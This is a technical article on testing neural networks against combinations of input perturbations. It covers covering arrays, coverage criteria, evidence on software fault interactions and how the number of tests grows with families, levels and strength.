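# Testing neural networks on combinations of perturbations: covering arrays, coverage criteria and cost

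## Perturbation families, severity levels and the space of combinations

Robustness testing of a neural network means running the network on altered inputs and checking whether its answers stay correct. A tester might darken a photograph, add rain to it or blur it as a shaking camera would. For text, the alterations include typing errors, synonyms and stray punctuation. Inputs in everyday use are seldom as clean as those in a test set, and a network that classifies clean photographs almost perfectly can still fail on ordinary poor-quality ones. Most robustness testing applies one kind of alteration at a time. Combination testing applies several to the same input, to represent conditions such as those a camera normally meets on a wet road at night.

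A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) covers statistical tests of neural networks' robustness. It would require evaluators to test each perturbation separately where possible, then test "meaningful combinations of perturbations". The clause gives no rule for deciding which combinations are meaningful or how many are enough. As of June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the document as under development, with voting closed.

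### One family at a time

A perturbation family is one kind of change to an input, such as rain, motion blur or spelling errors. In combinatorial testing, which comes from ordinary software engineering, a family is called a "factor". A severity level is one of a few fixed strengths at which the tester applies a family, and level 0 means that the family is absent. The seed input is the original photograph or sentence that the tester alters.

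The best-known use of this scheme is ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built from ImageNet's labelled photographs in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) at five severities each, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. To score a classifier, they added up its error rates over the five severities of each type, divided each sum by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averaged the 15 ratios as percentages. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7.

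None of the 75 settings deliberately combines two families. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, though, so a noisy image is also slightly compressed. Yet the paper's introduction states that people are not confused by snow, blur, pixelation and "novel combinations of these".

ImageNet-C is mostly outdated as a test of current models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that scores on it were levelling off, and traced this to training sets scraped from the web, which already contain many blurred and compressed pictures. Their replacement uses six highly artificial distortions at five intensities, but still applies only one distortion per image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, also applied one change at a time when they tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used 49 kinds of image change, 42 at three severities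 and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, had already objected that testing changes one at a time ignores how visual conditions work, since rain, fog and bright sun can all be present at once.

A severity level ranks strength only within one perturbation family, so applying every family at level 2 does not make them equally severe. Saxena and colleagues found that glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, reduced the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 percentage points at its low level, while darkening at its high level reduced it by 1.6.

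Even within one perturbation family, a higher severity level may not be harder for a model. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models under 19 corruption types and found that mild corruption can raise accuracy. When alterations are placed at random, the stronger version also may not include all the changes in the weaker one. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, perturbed written questions about images, and their higher levels can put typing errors in different places from the lower levels. A model that passes at the highest level may therefore still fail at a lower one.

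### Configurations and robustness scores

Consider a network that recognises objects from a car's camera, and four families that matter to it, each at three levels:

| Family | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | day | dusk | night |
| Rain | none | light | heavy |
| Motion blur | none | mild | strong |
| Sensor noise | none | low | high |

At least three of these four tend to occur together. A camera needs a longer exposure in the dark to collect enough light, and *Zero-Reference Joint Low-Light Enhancement and Deblurring via Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) notes that long exposure frequently brings motion blur and more noise. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Extreme Darkness Meets Motion Blur*, also say that darkness, noise and camera motion often occur together in handheld photography.

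The table is coarse. The photographs in that study range from 0.01 down to 0.0001 lux, a hundredfold difference in illumination, and a tester could label all of them "night". Running every level of a family tests only the points the tester picked and leaves the values between them untested.

A configuration is a choice of one level for every family: night, heavy rain, mild blur, no noise. With four families at three levels there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 of them. The order of a configuration is the number of families that it applies at a level above 0, so the one just given has order 3. The 81 divide up unevenly:

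| Order | Configurations |
|---|---|
| 0 (day, dry, sharp, noise-free) | 1 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 |

Testing one perturbation at a time, as in ImageNet-C, covers only the eight configurations of order 1 and the clean baseline, or nine of the 81 configurations. Nearly three fifths of the 81 are of order 3 or 4.

The count of 81 configurations for the driving example assumes that perturbations are applied in a fixed order. Blurring a picture and then adding noise gives a different image from adding noise and then blurring, because blurring last averages the noise away. Mason and colleagues treated the order as part of the test, so six corruptions gave them 30 ordered pairs instead of 15. Counted this way, the driving example has 633 configurations. But 81 is the right number for a camera, where the perturbations have a natural order: light and rain belong to the scene, blur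 builds up while the shutter is open, and the sensor adds noise last. Wang and colleagues generated their blurred dark photographs by adding blur before noise, to keep the noise realistic.

The tester also decides what counts as one family. Fog lowers contrast and softens edges, so a tester could treat it as a single family or as a mixture of two. Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) point out in *TESTIFAI* that benchmarks usually treat such compound effects as indivisible, so users cannot vary the parts separately.

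They also give the measure that most of the later comparisons need. The robustness score of a configuration is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under it. Write σ for the configuration, M for the model, x₁ to x_N for the seed inputs with correct labels y₁ to y_N, and π_σ for the operation that applies every family at the level σ specifies. Then

$$r_\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[M(\pi_\sigma(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

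where the bracketed term counts 1 if the model's answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. If the network gets 870 of 1,000 photographs right under night with heavy rain, the score of that configuration is 0.87. The score of the order-0 configuration is ordinary accuracy.

The score is an average, so it hides which inputs failed. Even when few tests fail, the failures can be spread over many inputs. For two of the models that Wan and Wang tested, questions that had passed every single-family test failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests, yet 26–29% of those questions failed at least one.

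### Deciding what counts as a failure

The formula requires a correct answer for every perturbed input. In software testing, the rule for deciding whether an output is a failure is called a test oracle, and finding one is often the expensive part. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that human labels, the obvious oracle, are impractical because confidence in a large model can require millions of test inputs, too many to pay people to label.

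Perturbation testing avoids most of this labelling by choosing changes that should not alter the right answer, such as adding rain to a photograph of a stop sign. Each perturbed version keeps the label of its seed photograph, so 1,000 labelled photographs supply the answers for all 81,000 images in the driving example. This is metamorphic testing, a method from 1998 in which the tester specifies how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way.

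The rule comes in two versions. The first compares the output with the seed's correct label, as the robustness score does, and the second compares it with the model's own output on the seed. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the first version for ImageNet-C. For a companion benchmark of slowly changing image sequences, they used a variant of the second, comparing the model's output on each frame with its output on the previous frame (or, for noise, on the clean image). The two versions can disagree when the model misclassifies the seed. If it mistakes a lorry for a bus both by day and at night, it fails under the first version and passes under the second. The main advantage of the second version is that it needs no labels.

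Some outputs, such as steering angles, need a tolerance because no single angle is correct for a given road. *DeepTest* (2017), an early study of networks that steer cars, assumes that the steering angle should not change much when the weather, light or sharpness of the image changes. Requiring an identical angle would produce many false alarms, and a loose limit would miss real errors. *DeepTest* therefore accepts an angle on a perturbed image if its squared error, measured against the human driver's angle, is at most λ times the model's average squared error on the original images, where the tester sets λ.

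The unchanged-label rule assumes that a perturbation doesn't alter the correct output, which isn't always true. Rotating a road scene by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, and *DeepTest* excludes such cases. In text, a misspelling can turn one word into another. When Terragni's group checked 937 reported violations in language models by hand, only about 62% were true failures. Combining perturbations adds another difficulty, because a sign may be legible at night, in heavy rain, under strong blur or with high noise, but not under all four together.

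### Equal apart, unequal together

Results on the nine easily tested configurations do not determine results on the other 72, as a small invented example shows. Two models are tested on the same ten photographs, and both get all ten right by day in dry weather.

| Model | Night | Heavy rain | Night with heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Out of ten photographs, model A gets 9 and 10 wrong at night, in rain, and with both perturbations together, so its accuracy is 0.8 in all three conditions. Model B also scores 0.8 at night and 0.8 in rain, but it gets 9 and 10 wrong at night and 7 and 8 wrong in rain. With both perturbations it gets all four wrong, which alone would lower its accuracy to 0.6. It also gets 1, 2 and 3 wrong, which it got right under each perturbation separately, so its accuracy falls to 0.3. A benchmark that reports one score per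 perturbation family would give the two models the same scores.

Separate results for each photograph would have explained part of the gap. They would have shown that model B fails on different photographs at night and in rain, which suggests a result of about 0.6. But no single-family test results, however detailed, would identify photographs 1 to 3 as vulnerable.

Such effects are called interactions, meaning that several perturbations together have an effect different from what their separate effects predict under a stated rule. The rule must be stated because it determines whether a result counts as an interaction. *TESTIFAI* (Arif et al.) multiplies the separate scores, so 0.9 and 0.8 predict 0.72 if the perturbations act independently. Here the prediction would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. By that rule model A also shows an interaction, because it scores 0.16 above the prediction, although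 each of its ten photographs gave the result expected from its separate tests. Under the rule "a photograph fails in combination if it fails under either perturbation alone", model A shows no interaction and model B scores 0.3 below the prediction.

Even when two results on a combination of perturbations have the same average score, they can differ in which questions the model gets right. Wan and Wang give an example with four questions that a model answers correctly when nothing is perturbed. It gets questions 1 and 2 right when the image is perturbed, and 1 and 3 when the text is perturbed. Suppose it again gets two right when both are perturbed. If those are 1 and 3, the model still correctly answers question 1, the only one it got right under each perturbation separately. If they are 2 and 3, it gets question 1 wrong, but the average is the same. This kind of failure occurs in one of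 their real cases, where a model correctly answered "Black" with slight blur in the image, and again with a few misread characters in the question, but answered "Brown" with both.

### Which configurations to run

The driving example has only 81 configurations, so one would run them all. Realistic spaces are far larger. The 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C, each either absent or at one of five severities, make about 470 billion configurations. In 2017, *DeepTest* already described the space of combined transformations as too large to explore exhaustively. Researchers disagree about what to do when only some configurations can be tested.

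One way to cover combinations systematically is to use a covering array, a short list of configurations in which every combination of levels for any two families, or any three, occurs at least once. This assumes that a few families are enough to trigger most failures. Another approach is to measure coverage of something other than the perturbations. *DeepTest* measured coverage of neurons, keeping combined transformations that activated neurons earlier images had left inactive, on the assumption that new internal activity is a sign of new behaviour.

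The remaining two approaches do not aim for coverage. *TESTIFAI* runs the configurations of order 1 and 2 and trains a small auxiliary model to predict the scores of the rest, which works to the extent that scores on pairs of families predict scores on larger combinations. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for the configurations that reduce the model's accuracy the most while the input still resembles the original.

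These approaches are hard to compare because they don't all have the same goal. A covering array guarantees that the tests include certain combinations, but it does not show how the network scores on the configurations left out. A predictor can estimate the average score over the whole space well and still miss one disastrous configuration. A search may find that configuration, but the failures it collects are not a representative sample for estimating the average.

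## The case for covering arrays: every combination of a few perturbations at least once

The case for covering arrays comes from research on why ordinary programs fail. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) argue in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that testers can skip most combinations of settings because a failure seldom depends on more than a few settings. They give the example of a router that fails only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. Any test with that protocol and traffic above that rate exposes the fault, whatever the other settings are. If every fault in a system depends on at most t settings, a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t settings will trigger every fault.

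The empirical half of the argument for covering arrays is the interaction rule: one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST now applies the rule to systems that contain neural networks. In *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, NIST recommends that tests of self-driving cars cover combinations of conditions such as lighting, rain and fog. As an example, it attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

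### Nine rows for four families

A covering array, written CA(N; t, k, v), is a table with N rows and k columns, filled with v different symbols. In any t columns, every possible sequence of t symbols appears in at least one row. In perturbation testing, each column is a perturbation family, each symbol is a severity level, and each row is a configuration to run. The number t is the strength of the array, and testers call strength 2 pairwise. The smallest N for which an array exists with given t, k and v is the covering array number, CAN(t, k, v).

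The driving example has four families at three levels each, so a pairwise array for it is a CA(N; 2, 4, 3). Light and rain alone have nine combinations of levels, and each row can hold only one, so N is at least 9. Nine rows are also enough. Each combination of light level a and rain level b gets one row, with blur and noise set to the remainders of a + b and a + 2b after division by 3.

| Row | Light (a) | Rain (b) | Motion blur (a + b) | Sensor noise (a + 2b) |
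|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 day | 0 none | 0 none | 0 none |
| 2 | 0 day | 1 light | 1 mild | 2 high |
| 3 | 0 day | 2 heavy | 2 strong | 1 low |
| 4 | 1 dusk | 0 none | 1 mild | 1 low |
| 5 | 1 dusk | 1 light | 2 strong | 0 none |
| 6 | 1 dusk | 2 heavy | 0 none | 2 high |
| 7 | 2 night | 0 none | 2 strong | 2 high |
| 8 | 2 night | 1 light | 0 none | 1 low |
| 9 | 2 night | 2 heavy | 1 mild | 0 none |

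Heavy rain with low noise is in row 3, dusk without blur is in row 6, and strong blur with high noise is in row 7. No pair is missing because choosing levels for any two perturbations leaves exactly one solution for a and b. For example, strong blur and high noise require a + b = 2 and a + 2b = 2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = 0, so a = 2, which is a dry night.

Each of the six pairs of families has nine combinations of levels, 54 in total, and each occurs exactly once in this table. The table is therefore also an orthogonal array, in which every combination occurs equally often. Grindal, Offutt and Andler (2004), in *Combination Testing Strategies*, trace such tables back to Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. A covering array only needs every combination to occur at least once, so testers can compute arrays for much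 larger problems.

### What the nine rows leave out

Night and heavy rain occur together only in row 9, with mild blur and no noise. The array never combines night, heavy rain and strong blur, so a network that fails only under those three together would pass all nine tests. Any three of the families have 27 possible combinations of levels, and the array contains nine of them.

The rows are also an unrepresentative sample of the 81 configurations. Row 1 is the clean image, and each of the other eight applies exactly three of the four families. Renaming the levels would change this mix, but a tester who follows the formula with level 0 as "absent" gets the version above.

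The tester needs strength 3 to cover every triple. Any three families have 27 combinations of levels, so the array needs at least 27 rows. Again, the minimum is enough. The tester can take all 27 combinations of light, rain and blur, and set the noise level to the remainder when the sum of their levels is divided by 3. Night, heavy rain and strong blur now appear together, but only without noise, so the configuration with all four families at level 2 is still absent. Strength 4 would include it, but would require running all 81 configurations.

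Covering arrays save more tests when there are more factors. Kuhn and colleagues give an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of levels for any three of ten on–off settings, which have 1,024 possible configurations. The next section gives the formulas for such numbers.

### Building an array one family at a time

Simple formulas like a + 2b exist only for certain numbers of families and levels. Real test plans are less regular, with six levels of one perturbation and two of another. Nobody has a general method for finding the smallest array, and proving that a known array is the smallest can be very hard. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) proves that 18 rows are the minimum for covering all triples of 17 to 20 on–off factors. One computation in the proof ran for almost 512 days.

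Testers therefore use programs that produce small arrays, though not necessarily the smallest. NIST's own tool uses IPOG, a method that Lei, Kacker and colleagues published in 2007 (*IPOG*). It starts with every combination of levels from the first t families, then adds the remaining families one by one, each in two steps. In horizontal growth, the program gives each existing row the level of the new family that covers the most combinations still missing. In vertical growth, it adds rows to cover any combinations that remain.

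For a pairwise array of the driving example, IPOG would start with the nine combinations of light and rain. Adding blur creates 18 pairs to cover, nine with light and nine with rain. Suppose that the program takes the lower level whenever two levels are equally good:

| Light | Rain | Blur chosen | New pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | none | none | 2 |
| day | light | mild | 2 |
| day | heavy | strong | 2 |
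| dusk | none | mild | 2 |
| dusk | light | none | 2 |
| dusk | heavy | none | 1 |
| night | none | strong | 2 |
| night | light | none | 1 |
| night | heavy | mild | 2 |

That covers 16 of the 18 pairs. The missing pairs are dusk with strong blur, and light rain with strong blur. Vertical growth first adds a row with dusk, strong blur and a blank for rain. Lei and colleagues call this blank a "don't care" value, because any level could go there without losing coverage. The program then fills the blank with light rain, so one extra row covers both missing pairs. It adds noise next, by the same two steps.

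The result has ten rows, one more than necessary, because the program chose no blur for the row with dusk and light rain. Strong blur would also have covered two new pairs there, and choosing it would have allowed a nine-row array. Lei and colleagues' own worked example, a strength-3 array for three two-level factors and one three-level factor, also has more rows than necessary. IPOG begins with eight rows, has to cover 36 triples when it adds the last factor, and finishes with 14 rows, although 12 are enough. The size of the array also depends on the order in which vertical growth handles the missing combinations. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015), in *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, replaced the original arbitrary order with a calculated one and got smaller arrays for many real systems.

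ACTS, the free NIST tool that uses IPOG, generates arrays of strength 2 to 6. It can also mix strengths, so a tester who worries most about light, rain and blur can cover every three-way combination of their settings and only pairs for everything else. PICT, from Microsoft, is another widely used generator. Both tools let the tester exclude combinations that make no sense, which a later section discusses.

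### Pairwise and the simpler criteria

Pairwise coverage is one of several criteria for combining levels. Each-choice coverage, which Grindal's group call "each-used", requires only that every level of every family appear in some test. In the driving example, three rows achieve this by setting every family to level 0 in the first, level 1 in the second and level 2 in the third. Together they contain 18 of the 54 pairs.

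Base-choice coverage starts from a base test made of the most common level of each factor and changes one factor at a time. With a clean daytime image as the base, the tests are the clean image and the eight configurations of order 1. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, which apply one corruption at a time, therefore follow base-choice coverage, though not under that name. Base-choice coverage takes nine tests here, as many as the pairwise array, but they contain only 30 of the 54 pairs, missing all 24 in which both families are present.

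The same number of runs can therefore cover either every pair of families or every family on its own. Neither criterion includes the other, since the pairwise array above has no row with only one family. The software-testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, *Software and systems engineering* (2021), groups methods of this kind under "combinatorial test design techniques" and has a matching clause on measuring their coverage. It lists them among the techniques that derive tests from a specification, along with random and metamorphic testing.

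### The evidence from software faults

The required strength is an empirical question that apparently nobody had studied before NIST began to in 1999. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data. For each report, they counted how many conditions had to hold at once for the failure to occur. The 2010 handbook lists the NASA results alongside those from five other collections. Each figure below is the percentage of faults that needed at most the given number of conditions.

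| Software | 1 condition | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 4 | At most 5 | At most 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

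The collision-avoidance study used planted faults, which someone had put into the program on purpose. The others arose naturally.

Pairwise testing, which many testers use by default, would have found between 53% and 97% of these faults. Results can also vary widely within one program. A separate study of the planning software in NASA's Deep Space 1 probe found that pairs exposed over 80% of the correctness and convergence flaws but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn and colleagues consider pairwise testing insufficient for critical software and recommend strengths up to 6.

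Later data fit the same pattern. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) adds faults from the MySQL database, the Apache server and the NeoKylin operating system, among others, and reports no failure that involved more than six variables. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) generated 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects.

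Some of the older numbers are less certain than they look. The medical-device row rests on 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports didn't contain enough detail to count the conditions. For the browser and the server, some reports did not make clear whether a condition was necessary, and the analysts made conservative assumptions, so some of the high counts may be too high. The data may also underrepresent failures that need many conditions. Apart from the planted ones, these are all failures that somebody noticed and could explain, and a failure that needs eight conditions is rarer and harder to explain. Comparisons with exhaustive testing partly address this concern. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that covering all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did, but such comparisons are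 possible only where exhaustive testing is.

The NIST group suggests that faults depend on so few variables because programs seldom make decisions on many at once. They examined 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in aircraft software. Of these, 74.1% contained one variable, 93.7% at most two and 98.2% at most three, although one contained 19. Few faults will depend on five variables if few branches do.

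This explanation does not carry over to a neural network, which has no branch that reads "if night and heavy rain". NIST makes the same distinction when it explains why older coverage measures don't suit networks, whose behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of data rather than on written logic. Evidence that combinations of a few factors trigger faults in networks would therefore have to come from networks. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues propose only as a hypothesis that combinations of a small number of image transformations could trigger a network's inconsistent behaviour.

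### What the guarantee assumes

A covering array of strength t is certain to reveal every fault involving t or fewer factors only if the fault appears whenever its combination of levels occurs, each test clearly passes or fails, and no other factor in the same row hides the fault. The tester must also have chosen the right factors and levels, because one level of a continuous quantity such as brightness has to represent a whole range of values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo call testing on such ranges "pseudoexhaustive" for this reason.

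The requirement that a combination always triggers its fault is met in the router example, where the protocol and the traffic rate determine whether the fault occurs. It is not met when a network has to recognise a stop sign at night in heavy rain, because the result also depends on the photograph. The network may get 870 of 1,000 photographs right under that combination and 930 right by day in the same rain. The combination then raises the failure rate but does not trigger a fault in the software sense.

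A tester can restore a yes-or-no result by setting a limit, for example by counting a configuration as a failure if its robustness score is below 0.85. But then the number of factors a fault involves depends on the limit. Suppose a network scores 1.0 on clean images, each family at level 2 multiplies the score by 0.9, and level 1 does not lower it. Two families at level 2 give 0.81, three give 0.73 and four give 0.66.

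| Limit for passing | Families needed for a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 4 |

With the limit at 0.70, only one of the 81 configurations fails, and neither the nine-row array nor the 27-row array contains it. The network has no interactions by the multiplication rule, yet it takes four families to make it fail. Small independent losses can accumulate into a high-order failure. The software data provide little evidence about failures of this kind, because a program with a faulty branch doesn't get slightly worse with each additional condition.

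One condition in a program can hide a fault by stopping the faulty code from running, which testers call masking. Kuhn and colleagues give a short function of five on/off variables, a to e. If a and b are both on, it returns 1. Otherwise, if c and d are both on, it should return 2, but a fault makes it return something else. A test with a, b, c and d all on passes because the function returns before it reaches the faulty line. The faulty line involves only two variables, but a test must also have a or b off to expose it, so a pairwise array may miss it.

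A similar problem can occur with perturbed images. Strong blur might smear away the rain streaks that a network mistakes for lane markings. Probably more often, one family of perturbations overwhelms the rest. If high noise alone makes the network fail, rows 2, 6 and 7 of the nine-row array will fail whatever else they contain. Nine of the 27 pairs among light, rain and blur appear only in those rows. Night with strong blur, for example, occurs only in row 7, so the tester would learn nothing about that pair.

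Defenders have good replies to parts of this. One is to judge each photograph separately. A fixed network's answer on a given photograph under a given configuration is either right or wrong, so each test passes or fails without a limit on the average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues generate a separate array for each seed image. Their networks output steering angles, so they still need a tolerance, and they count a test as failed if the angle differs from its value on the original image by more than a set threshold.

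To deal with overwhelming levels, they also apply every transformation to the seed image alone before building the array, and discard those that already push the angle past the threshold. In their illustration, a tester starts with five levels of contrast and five of rotation, finds that the highest contrast and the two largest rotations fail by themselves, and combines only the other seven. Software testers have a related rule of putting at most one invalid value in each test. After this filtering, a failure under a combination cannot be caused by one level alone. The filter requires one extra run per level for each image, and the array does not test the discarded levels in combination.

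Different photographs can also be tested with different covering arrays. Hiess and Kampel note that a covering array remains one when the symbols in a column are renamed. Adding 0, 1 or 2 to every blur level in the nine-row table, and independently to every noise level (again keeping remainders), gives nine pairwise arrays that together contain each of the 81 configurations exactly once. If 1,000 photographs are divided into nine groups, with one array per group, each photograph gets nine tests and each configuration is tested on about 111 photographs. No single photograph is tested on every triple, but a configuration that makes the network fail on most photographs will show up.

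None of this answers the objection that small losses accumulate. A defender can respond by raising the strength or by making the weaker claim that an array is at least a systematic spread of tests. NIST relies on the weaker claim when it suggests that measuring coverage of the input space "may be the only way to evaluate test adequacy" for autonomous systems. This argument supports measuring coverage when nothing better is available. It doesn't depend on the interaction rule being true of networks, but it also gives the tester no reason to stop at strength 2, 3 or 6.

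The method may also work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo of the NIST group warned early on. Some driving networks depend on such sequences. For example, one of the three steering models that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested bases each angle on the current frame and the 99 before it, but an array of conditions for single frames leaves out the order in which the conditions occur.

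### Finding out which pair caused a failure

Suppose row 9 fails and the other eight rows pass. Row 9 combines night, heavy rain, mild blur and no noise, so it contains six pairs of levels, four triples and one combination of all four. Any of these could have caused the failure.

Kuhn and colleagues describe a process of elimination that lists the combinations in the failing tests and crosses out every one that also occurs in a passing test. This rules out the single levels, because night also occurs in rows 7 and 8, which passed, and heavy rain and mild blur each occur in two other passing rows. It rules out none of the pairs, because the array keeps the number of tests low by including each pair in only one row, so the process can't isolate the cause of the failure.

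This is a little easier with perturbations than with software settings, because level 0 means that a family is absent. If we assume that the absence of noise is harmless, the possible causes are night with heavy rain, night with mild blur, heavy rain with mild blur, and all three together. For a single photograph, three more tests, each applying only one of those pairs, would tell them apart. Average scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.72 in row 9 might reflect only the sum of three separate losses, or it might include a further loss from combining them. The nine rows can't distinguish these cases because none of them applies a family alone. The tester would have to add the eight configurations of order 1, for a total of 17.

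Larger systems have far more possible causes to rule out. A single test with 20 factors contains 4,845 combinations of four. Elimination can also identify the wrong combination when one factor masks another. In the five-variable function above, c and d are both on in at least one passing test, so elimination rules out that pair even though it is the one in the faulty line. It identifies two triples instead: c and d on with a off, and c and d on with b off.

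Locating arrays avoid part of the problem by including extra rows, chosen so that different causes produce different patterns of failing tests. Engineers have used them to screen wireless networks. For ordinary software, the handbook advises skipping these methods when the source code is available and finding the error with a debugger. A network's weights contain no faulty line to find, so perturbation testing usually requires the extra runs.

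## How the number of tests grows with families, levels and strength

The nine-row array for the driving example saves only 72 runs, but the saving grows quickly with the number of families. Take k families, each at v levels including level 0. Running every configuration takes $v^k$ tests. Running only the configurations of order 2 or less takes

$$1 + k(v-1) + \binom{k}{2}(v-1)^2$$

tests: the unperturbed input, each family alone at each of its v − 1 levels above 0, and each pair of families at each combination of those levels. For the driving example that is 1 + 8 + 24 = 33.

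A covering array of strength t needs at least $v^t$ rows, one for each combination of levels of any t families. The number of families does not appear in this minimum. It does affect the true size, but only through its logarithm. With six levels per family (absent plus five severities, as in ImageNet-C), the counts are:

| Test plan | 10 families | 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Every configuration | 60,466,176 | about 3.7 quadrillion |
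| Every configuration of order 2 or less | 1,176 | 4,851 |
| Pairwise array, size guaranteed by a random argument | 263 | 314 |
| Pairwise array, size reached by construction | 51 | 81 |

The 1,176 configurations test each pair of perturbations with nothing else present, while the 51 rows test each pair only alongside several others. If an array uses the six levels about equally often, level 0 fills only a sixth of its cells, so an average row applies about eight of the ten families at once.

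### A bound from random rows

The logarithm comes from a short probability argument, which Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, set out before improving on it. Fill a table of N rows by choosing every level at random, with all v levels equally likely. A given t-way combination, such as night with heavy rain, appears in a given row with probability $v^{-t}$. The row therefore misses it with probability $1 - v^{-t}$, and all N rows miss it with probability $(1 - v^{-t})^N$. There are $\binom{k}{t}v^t$ combinations to cover, so the expected number of gaps is

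$$\binom{k}{t}v^t\left(1-v^{-t}\right)^N$$

Suppose N is large enough to bring this below 1. Some table must have no more gaps than the average, and the number of gaps is a whole number, so some table has none. Solving for N shows that a covering array exists once

$$N > \frac{\ln\binom{k}{t} + t\ln v}{\ln\left(\frac{v^t}{v^t-1}\right)}$$

The number of families affects the bound only through $\ln\binom{k}{t}$, which is at most $t \ln k$. Levels and strength have a much larger effect because the denominator is close to $1/v^t$, which makes the bound roughly $v^t$ times the logarithm of the number of combinations.

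Ten families at six levels have 45 × 36 = 1,620 pairs of levels to cover. Dividing the logarithm of 1,620 (7.39) by the logarithm of 36/35 (0.0282) gives 262.3, so 263 rows are enough. Twenty families have 6,840 pairs, more than four times as many, but the bound rises only to 314. At strength 3, ten families have 25,920 triples, and the bound is about 2,190 rows, compared with 60,466,176 possible configurations.

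The number of tests N must grow at least logarithmically with the number of families k, whichever method builds the array. If two families had identical columns, they would always appear at the same level, and the array would miss every combination in which their levels differ. All k columns must therefore be different. N rows allow only $v^N$ different columns, so N must be at least $\log_v k$.

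The argument proves that a 263-row array exists, but 263 rows drawn at random will often miss at least one pair. Random rows cover most pairs quickly and the last few slowly. On average, 51 random rows, as many as in the constructed array, would cover about 76% of the pairs, and 100 rows would cover about 94%.

Sarkar and Colbourn get a better bound by drawing fewer random rows, then adding one row for each combination still missing. In the ten-family case, 136 random rows leave about 35 combinations missing on average, for a total of 171 rows instead of 263. The method needs very little software, but the resulting array is still more than three times as long as the best constructed array.

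### Sizes that constructions reach

Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, tabulated the smallest arrays then known, together with proven lower limits. These are their figures for ten families at six levels, beside the bound from random rows:

| Strength | Minimum from $v^t$ | Proven lower limit | Smallest known array (2010) | Random-row bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
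| 2 | 36 | 41 | 51 | 263 |
| 3 | 216 | 246 | 393 | about 2,190 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1,476 | 3,287 | about 16,200 |

Each extra unit of strength multiplies the size of the known array by about eight. The smallest possible array must be at least six times as large as the smallest array with one less unit of strength and one fewer family. For example, in an array that covers every triple among ten families, the rows where a given family is at level 0 must cover every pair among the other nine, which takes at least 41 rows. The same holds for each of the six levels, so the full array needs at least 6 × 41 = 246 rows.

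The 393-row array covers every triple with a third as many tests as testing all 1,176 configurations of order 2 or less. A strength-4 array needs more tests than those 1,176 configurations.

Adding families increases the number of tests much less. Colbourn and Torres-Jimenez (2013), in *Profiles of covering arrays of strength two*, give a rule that multiplies the number of families while only adding rows. In its simplest case, each family in the 51-row array for ten families gets a twin that copies its level in every row. Any two families that are not twins of each other are already covered. Twins are covered only when their levels are equal, which leaves 30 ordered pairs of unequal levels. Thirty more rows cover these, each setting all the originals to one level and all the twins to another. This gives 81 rows for 20 families, and doubling the number of families again adds at most 30 more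 rows.

For very large numbers of families, the minimum number of tests is even lower. Sarkar and Colbourn cite a proof that the smallest pairwise array for $k$ families with $v$ levels each approaches $(v/2)\log_2 k$ rows. At six levels, doubling the number of families therefore adds three rows on average.

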